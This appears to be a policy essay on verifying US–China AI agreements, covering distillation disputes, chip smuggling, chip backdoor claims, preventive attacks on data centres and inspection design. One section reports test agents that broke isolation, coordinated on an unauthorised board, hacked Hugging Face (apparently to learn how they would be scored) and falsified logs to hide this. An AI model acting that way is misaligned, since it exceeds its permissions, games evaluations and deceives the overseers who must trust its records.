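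If the United States later accused China of letting software launch an attack, the two governments might first have to argue about whether a rule existed. They might then disagree about whether a commander had to approve each strike or only the whole operation. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

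Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his position in September. He did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. By late November neither government had announced that the incident channel was working.

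### Copied models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A Chinese company that does so breaks a contract without putting its government in breach of any commitment.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek replied in September, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper, that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in its training data but had used web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is common online. If a DeepSeek model sounds like ChatGPT, that is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

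Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who had reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek was innocent. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method suggested that it would have worked without OpenAI's outputs. The reproductions tested whether DeepSeek's explanation was possible, but could not show what DeepSeek had done.

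Anthropic disclosed much more in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. It also said it had detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

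Such a pattern would be hard to explain as ordinary use, but outsiders could not verify it because Anthropic held the records. The case was also weaker against some companies than others. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. A company might send that many questions just to compare a rival's model with its own. However, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's questions asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Such responses are more useful for training a model than for testing one.

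On 8 September 2026, three American bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to Huxiu. China responded to the charge but still attended the AI talks 12 days later, though neither side had to give up much to attend.

Under an agreement with a compute threshold, distillation could also explain why a Chinese model seemed too good for its declared training run, because an American company would already have done much of the computation. But to show that it hadn't broken the agreement, the Chinese company would have to admit to breaking a contract, and its government might prefer to leave the suspicion unanswered.

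### Chips in the wrong country

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best-supported US accusations concern smuggling, because prosecutors have had to take them to court. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department said that workers in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

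In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the men had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool auditors. If the allegation is true, inspectors under an AI agreement would need to test machines as well as count them.

A court can establish that someone smuggled chips without finding out who used them. In February 2026 a senior American official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies could not legally export to China. The official would not explain how the government knew. Two months earlier, Nvidia had responded to a report of smuggled chips at secret data centres by saying it had seen no evidence and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched. Nvidia had a commercial interest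 in playing down smuggling, though it was also well placed to hear about missing equipment. No independent body examined DeepSeek's computers, so the public had only the official's and Nvidia's statements to go on.

Even proof that a Chinese company had used restricted chips would not always have shown that it broke the law, because it might have rented them in a data centre abroad. A log showing that it had trained a model on American chips in Malaysia, for example, would not have shown whether it had smuggled any. China's developers had an incentive to rent chips this way. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on this kind of access, which it called a loophole, on 16 November 2026. Trump and Xi still met three days later.

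### Functions hidden in chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or extract information from it. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity and data protection and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence.

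The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted advanced chips to carry location tracking, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's chip-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. These were reasons to worry about future chips, but they did not show that the H20 contained such features.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued that a secret "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. That is a good reason for a chip company not to install one, but an intelligence agency might accept the risk. No independent party has published an examination of the H20 that settles the matter. Examiners might find a hidden function, but they would have difficulty ruling one out in a chip with billions of transistors. China had required Nvidia to prove that something did not exist,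 much as the Security Council had required of Iraq.

Two later reports made the suspicion easier to understand but did not confirm it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, but not built into Nvidia's chips. In December Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help customers locate their chips.

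American researchers want to build location verification into chips so that governments can check compliance with an AI agreement. Chinese officials may see this as a way for the US government to find data centres and perhaps disable them. If the United States supplied most of the chips, China would have good reason to insist on inspecting the verification equipment itself.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

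The accusers in the disputes over distillation and smuggling allege that someone chose to break a rule. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can now break into a computer system without anyone choosing to attack it.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored.

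Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' part in this kind of intrusion. So there is no serious dispute in either case that the agents got in. The US–China channel might not have covered either case, since Hugging Face is an American company and the portal was Australian.

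If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have asked Washington about it on 16 July. American officials could have checked with OpenAI and honestly replied that they knew of no such operation. Four days later they would have had to admit that an American company's agents were responsible. Chinese officials might have concluded that the first answer was a lie and that the evidence had forced Washington to confess. Soviet officials knew the truth when they denied it in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, but a government dealing with an AI agent may deny an attack because it doesn't yet know what happened.

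The agents at Hugging Face also falsified logs to conceal their actions. Investigators usually treat concealment as evidence of intent, but it is weaker evidence if agents conceal their actions without being instructed to. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered an intrusion, and that a deliberate attacker would falsify the logs 80% of the time. If agents acting without orders falsified logs only 5% of the time, finding falsified logs would raise the probability of a deliberate attack to 94%. If they falsified logs 40% of the time, the probability would rise only to 67%.

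A government that had ordered an attack could exploit the same doubt by blaming a badly supervised agent. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. OpenAI's records and METR's investigation would help, but Beijing might not trust an American company or non-profit to clear the American government.

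A model's origin doesn't settle who is responsible for an attack. In November Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. A year earlier, the American company Anthropic had reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its own model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had built the model but had neither ordered nor wanted the attack.

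## When might a state attack a suspected AI project on uncertain intelligence?

Governments have responded to suspected model copying and chip smuggling with complaints, prosecutions and export rules. But a government that believed a rival was close to a decisive advantage in AI might consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop the rival from gaining that advantage. It would probably have to decide on incomplete evidence, because outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips in a data centre are being used for.

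### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach one is that a state growing stronger cannot commit to keeping it. The state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but nobody can make it keep them once it is stronger.

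Suppose states A and B have 100 points to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, each loses 10 points and the winner takes all 200. A has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 points from fighting. Next year B will have a new weapon, and A's chance of winning will drop to 10%. A could then expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 points from war, so B would not need to give A anything. A therefore does better by attacking now, even if B offers it all of this year's 100 points.

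A deal that gave A 120 points and B 80 would leave both better off than a war this year, from which B expects only 70. But A would have to collect at least 20 of its points next year, when B could refuse to hand them over.

States usually choose whether to build the weapons that make them stronger, so a rival can try to deter them by threatening to attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that this threat would work if the rival could see a state start to build. War becomes likely when the state can hope to build in secret and reveal a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro regard the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a mistaken attack of this kind. In their model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is building nothing. This makes sense if the threat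 of an effective attack deters most real programmes, because a larger share of the remaining suspicions would then be false.

### How sure does an attacker need to be?

Let p be the probability that a suspected project is real and dangerous, and s the chance that an attack would stop it. Let L be the loss that stopping it would avert, and C the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. An attack is worth more than it costs if:

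p × s × L > C

If s is 0.5 and C is 5, a government facing a loss of 20 should attack only if p is above 50%. If the loss is 100, the threshold drops to 10%. A government that attacked whenever p was just over 10% would be wrong almost nine times in ten.

When the threshold is this low, weak evidence can be enough to justify an attack. An official who put the chance of a secret project at 1.5% would raise it to about 11% after a single alarm from the sensor in the earlier examples (80% detection, 10% false alarms). That would justify an attack if the loss were 100.

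The size of the loss is also a guess. If the project has only a one-in-five chance of letting the rival dominate, the expected loss falls from 100 to 20, and the state would again need to be 50% sure that the project exists to justify an attack. Two officials who agree about the intelligence can therefore disagree about attacking if they have different expectations of AI.

The rule assumes that an attack does the attacker the same harm whether or not the project is real. A mistaken attack probably does more harm, because it discredits the attacker and gives an innocent state a reason to arm. If that adds 20 points of harm, the probability that the project is real must exceed about 36%, rather than 10%, to justify an attack when the feared loss is 100 points.

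A government may also be able to wait for better evidence. If p is 30%, L is 100 and we leave out the extra harm from mistakes, attacking at once is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 10 points. If an inspection could reveal whether the project was real, the government would attack only if it was, and could expect 0.3 × (50 − 5) = 13.5 points. Waiting for the inspection is better as long as the attack's chance of success, initially 50%, stays above about 38%. Waiting for one more sensor reading is worth only 10.45 points, and that small advantage disappears if the chance of success falls to 48%.

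With AI, an attack's chance of success could fall quickly. A large site might finish a training run within a month, and once its owner had copied the model, destroying the data centre might achieve little. This would push a worried government to attack before the run ended.

But a finished model is not yet a military advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. If the conversion took years, the other state would have time to catch up or negotiate.

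### Four attacks and what came to light

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Nobody doubted that the reactor existed. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, while France argued that its technicians and international inspectors would notice. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the damaged reactor in 1982, concluded that it was badly suited to making plutonium.

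Israel was probably right that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, since captured Iraqi records show that he did. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack prompted Saddam to start a secret one. By 1991 that programme was much larger than American intelligence had realised. The attack's defenders think that an intact reactor might have given Saddam a bomb sooner, but nobody can test this.

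The United States had much weaker evidence when it fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum on 20 August 1998. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier, so the attack was partly retaliation. American officials also said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was one soil sample collected for the CIA near the factory. It reportedly contained a chemical used to make VX.

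Officials first said the factory sold no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of them. They also had not known who owned it. A chemist working for the owner later found no trace of the suspect chemical at the site. The United States opposed a UN investigation, and in 1999 it released the owner's frozen assets after he sued. Senior officials continued to defend the attack, but the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

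Israel had photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, that showed a reactor under construction closely resembling North Korea's at Yongbyon. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to attack, and Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared away the ruins. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one. Nobody has publicly identified a plutonium extraction plant.

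When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, the facts about the sites were clearer still. Inspectors had been measuring Iran's uranium, which included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%. That was close to bomb grade and enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The dispute was about Iran's intentions. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said it had evidence of secret weapons work, but published little that outsiders could check.

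The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants. Early American estimates of how long they had delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was, so the attackers lost their best source of information about the programme. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

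Israel and the United States correctly identified the buildings at Osirak, at al-Kibar and in Iran, and were mainly unsure what the owners intended. At al-Shifa, the United States was probably wrong about what the factory made. A suspected data centre might resemble al-Shifa, because an attacker could find it easily and still mistake what it was for. A whistleblower's account could then matter as much as the photographs of al-Kibar did.

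These cases are a poor guide to how often states attack, because they leave out plans that governments rejected. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. The countries that were attacked (Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Iran) had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do, so an attack on either could provoke far worse retaliation.

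### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt once ran Google; and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such attempt.

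Hendrycks and his co-authors start their argument with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' defences, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either way, its rivals would fear for their survival and try to disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the rivals could succeed, because large data centres are vulnerable and very expensive to protect. A state that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

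The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, while a state under MAIM threatens to act first, so it must judge what a rival's project will become. This is much harder than recognising that missiles have landed.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If this made overall progress even ten times as fast, ten years of development would take one.

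They also propose ways to make the standoff safer:

- States should agree in advance on a scale of responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks, which they consider probably unnecessary.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities.
- States should let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.
- States should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

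Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that a treaty to stop AI development would be ineffective without verification and the threat of force. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Those members would also need to be sure which data centre had broken the rules.

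It is not entirely clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney point this out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and one of MAIM's proposers conceded in a reply that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. He thinks that states can already disable each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so, and that they should preserve this vulnerability. Even if AI projects are as vulnerable today as he thinks, it might be wise to make them less so.

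### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. They might also count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model developed with much less computing infrastructure than leading American models needed.

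Arnold also thinks a breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret it. A government that feared this might attack on weak evidence, because missing a real threat would be worse than attacking by mistake. Its rival would know this and might attack first for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, states would have the same fears and fewer ways to manage them. They are right that the race causes these fears. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work, so the threat of sabotage could make rivals harder to watch.

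Hendrycks and his co-authors' answer therefore depends heavily on inspections. They also wrote that satellites could easily detect undeclared data centres, but that is too optimistic for sites that are small or that a state has tried to hide.

### Where is the line?

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a red line that others can monitor. He thinks fully automated AI research comes too late to serve as one, because a rival might have little time to respond once it began. States could also approach it in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. For example, today's programming assistants help AI researchers, and each new version may do slightly more of the work.

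Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. Under MAIM, a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it might need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He prefers an earlier red line that is easier to detect, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An earlier line would give states more time to check their evidence, but it would restrict many harmless uses of AI.

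Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But these projections are guesses about something nobody has done, so a government could not rely on them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid.

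This is a good argument against demanding an exact threshold, but the comparison is imperfect. Everyone would notice a national power cut, even if they argued about who had caused it. Under MAIM, a government might be unsure both where the threshold was and whether its rival had crossed it.

### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a state might continue its AI project even if it believed the threat of sabotage. Stopping would mean losing the project, which is the most that sabotage could take from it. If sabotage had a 50% chance of succeeding, the state would keep half its chance of success by continuing and none by stopping. Iklé saw the same weakness in responses that only restore the balance.

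Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can notice interference and restart from an earlier version. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had never seen this halt AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and players' choices are weak evidence of what governments would do. If sabotage only causes delays, a state may have to threaten much wider damage to deter its rival, which would increase the risk of war.

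Hendrycks and Khoja think that delay would still be useful. They argue that a rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, and that small responses would warn it of larger ones. If it ignored the warnings and fortified its data centres, they think it would reveal its hostile intentions. But fortification is not reliable evidence of hostility, because an innocent state that had just suffered sabotage would also want to protect itself, much as Iraq had reasons to be secretive after it had destroyed its weapons.

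The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his co-authors called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance was the coercive act, and could even count as an act of war. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect opinion to change. Current law is against their position. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Osirak.

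Difficulty with attribution could make mistakes more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because sabotage stops a project whether or not its owner can identify the culprit. This is true of the sabotage's direct effect, but the victim would still look for someone to blame and might choose the wrong country. It might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

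### Reasons to expect restraint

The reasons sabotage would be a poor deterrent may also make it unlikely. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI and could probably steal an American model. States have less to lose by waiting if no rival gains a long lead. AI development could also spread across many sites, and companies can rebuild data centres or move their work elsewhere. An attack on American or Chinese infrastructure could also lead to a war between nuclear powers.

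These points lower L and s and raise C. Suppose L is still 100, but an attack has only a 20% chance of working and C is 20. Then s × L is also 20, so a government would gain nothing by attacking even if it were certain that the project was real.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, gives a serious reason to worry about even a short lead. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month head start could produce five years of ordinary progress. A government would therefore care less about a rival's current lead than about whether the rival's AI research was about to accelerate, which is much harder to observe.

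*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes two views that help explain why leaders might still disagree. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to remove a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack, because an attacker could not test a perfect first strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a rival with AGI would be less threatening than MAIM's proposers fear. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival could soon disarm them might be enough to start a war.

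In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways a preventive war over AGI might start. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that the state that is behind would attack the leader. One possible reason is that a state that already had AGI would expect to lose less by attacking.

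All these forecasts rest on theory, analogy and exercises, because no state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that a state at war may treat data centres as targets, but not that it would start a war to destroy one. CNAS, an American think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China developing AGI.

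RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure to attack, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. The rule above explains both reactions, because a leader who imagines the worst assigns a higher L, while one who doubts the intelligence assigns a lower p.

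Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that a rival would have less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances.

Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM's advice to keep them vulnerable. Protection makes a mistaken attack less likely to succeed, and therefore less tempting. But a rival might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance, as Americans feared that the Krasnoyarsk radar was preparation for a national missile defence. Backup sites that inspectors can visit would raise less suspicion than a sealed underground complex, but disclosing their locations to inspectors would also help an attacker find them.

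## What keeps a disputed finding from ending an agreement?

Governments have several chances to keep a suspicion of cheating from ending an agreement. Negotiators can write rules that make compliance easy for others to check, inspectors can look for the facts, and diplomats can discuss them in private. If the dispute continues, an agreed body can judge the evidence, and a government convinced of a violation can choose a response that it can later undo. Past treaties include procedures for each of these steps, and researchers have begun to adapt them to AI.

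### Rules that outsiders can check

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos more easily than missiles. Sidney Graybeal, a former American arms control official, told senators that this led planners to switch from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

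The SALT I agreement on offensive weapons, signed in 1972 alongside the ABM Treaty, also had a rule that was much harder to check. It banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation said it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest light missile then in service as heavy. The Soviet delegation did not agree. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a large new missile, the United States complained but accepted that the text allowed it. The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined heavy missiles by weight, and set the limit so that the SS-19 still counted as light.

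The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such gaps were deliberate, because they suited weapons the Soviet Union was about to test. If so, better drafting would not have removed the disagreement, but the United States would have known in 1972 what it was agreeing to.

Shih and colleagues examine how governments could turn broad aims for AI into concrete claims that others can check. The draft superintelligence treaty by MIRI researchers has some rules of this kind. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if they share a site or have fast enough links. An inspector can count chips and measure a cable's capacity without knowing what the chips are calculating. The draft also treats unauthorised training above its limit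 as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

Such rules will go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. Under the earlier MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change a compute threshold immediately if delay was dangerous, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. But a company's training run could then be legal when it started and in breach a few days later, and the company's government might suspect a rival of arranging the change. Exempting runs already under way would prevent this, but would also let some dangerous ones continue.

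*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different safeguard, in which states would use AI agents designed to refuse instructions that break a treaty. This might prevent some violations, but an agent would still have to interpret vague treaty terms like "heavy". The article therefore considers dispute-settlement bodies and special rules of interpretation. Other parties would also need to confirm which agents a state was really using.

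### The inspection nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host must bring inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment and put away papers. In almost 30 years, no member has demanded a challenge inspection.

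Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation, which may expose an intelligence source, provoke a counter-request or turn up nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have not used challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. Each year without an inspection also makes the first request look more hostile. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but the absence of inspections cannot show this.

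States use short-notice inspections more readily when asking for one doesn't imply an accusation. In 1986, 35 states agreed in Stockholm that each could inspect the others' military exercises in Europe, with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and such inspections soon became routine. But an army loses less by showing its exercises than a company would by showing how it trains AI.

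Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on the chemical convention but made them easier to block. Their Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The earlier draft required only a majority of a 15-member council. In both versions, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only inspectors it has already approved, and no party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

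Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead let anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. False alarms would limit this approach. If a country had 1,000 monitored sites and a monthly check wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 120 false alarms a year, six times the draft's cap. To stay within the cap, the monthly rate would have to be below about 0.17%, or inspectors would have to clear most alarms by checking records before visiting.

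### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A host is more likely to admit inspectors if it can limit what they learn. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk but could not enter the factory.

Daley calls the equivalent requirement for AI "filterability". Inspectors should learn whether the host is complying and nothing else the equipment could reveal, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. For example, a device that both governments had examined could add up the operations in a training run and report only whether the total had passed 10^26, without showing inspectors the code, the data or the model.

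Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the possible range, so the parties would have to fix the questions in advance. Daley also wants limits on how long inspectors keep information, and tests of what an analyst could infer by repeating questions or combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole treaty against a determined state. Filterability also could not stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from their own sources.

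Daley also wants chips to report on their work while training is under way, so that inspectors can find a violation in time to stop it.

### Asking privately

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected violations. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), it met in Geneva at least twice a year, and its members thought privacy made their exchanges more frank. The commission could not rule on who was right, but several disputes ended there in the 1970s.

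| Suspicion | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|
| New Soviet silos might hold extra missiles | Moscow said they were launch-control posts; later intelligence agreed, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
| The Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar for missile defence | Moscow denied it, but the activity stopped soon after Washington complained |
| The Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers | Moscow admitted the delay and finished the work in 1976, before starting sea trials of more replacement submarines |
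| American shelters were hiding missile silos from satellites | Washington almost halved their size, then stopped using them in 1979 |

The commission let a government change its behaviour without admitting a violation. The Soviet Union removed a net from a test silo while insisting that the agreement did not cover it, and the United States gave up its shelters while maintaining that they were legal. The United States also checked its suspicions before raising them. In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had blinded satellites with lasers, and found that the satellites had detected fires along broken gas pipelines.

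This favourable account comes from the State Department, which was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II. According to a much harsher list of alleged violations in the CIA archive, the control posts looked too much like missile silos and Moscow repeatedly falsified its dismantling reports. Most of these disputes were also minor, and both governments wanted another treaty.

The commission stalled in the 1980s. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, writes that the Reagan administration played down its role and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, claims that Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to make accusations but not to explore questionable activities with the Soviets. Weinberger called the commission "an Orwellian memory hole" for American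 complaints. Reagan claimed in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, that there had been "extensive exchanges" in the commission. Both accounts could be true, because officials can exchange accusations at length without trying to resolve them.

Private talks can hide a violation, as Weinberger argued. The United States reduced this risk in the 1970s by telling congressional committees about any understandings it reached. An AI commission could do the same, and the new US-China incident channel could carry its first questions.

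Speed would matter more than it did in Geneva. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Five days might be too short for an honest answer. After Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack, OpenAI took four days to link the attack to its own agents. A government would be less likely to issue a false denial if it were allowed to answer "we do not know yet" at the deadline.

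### Who decides, and on what proof?

If talks fail, the parties may want someone else to judge the dispute, but the best evidence is often secret. The IAEA faced this problem in February 1993, when its director general, Hans Blix, showed its governing board American satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The meeting was closed, which let the board judge the secret evidence. Samples taken by the agency's own inspectors also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The board demanded access to the site, but North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

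The MIRI draft gives the final decision to its Executive Council but sets no standard of proof. As a last resort, it also lets a state sabotage or attack another state's AI project on "credible evidence", a term it does not define. The council reviews such action only afterwards. The OPCW's investigators in Syria at least had a stated standard, "reasonable grounds".

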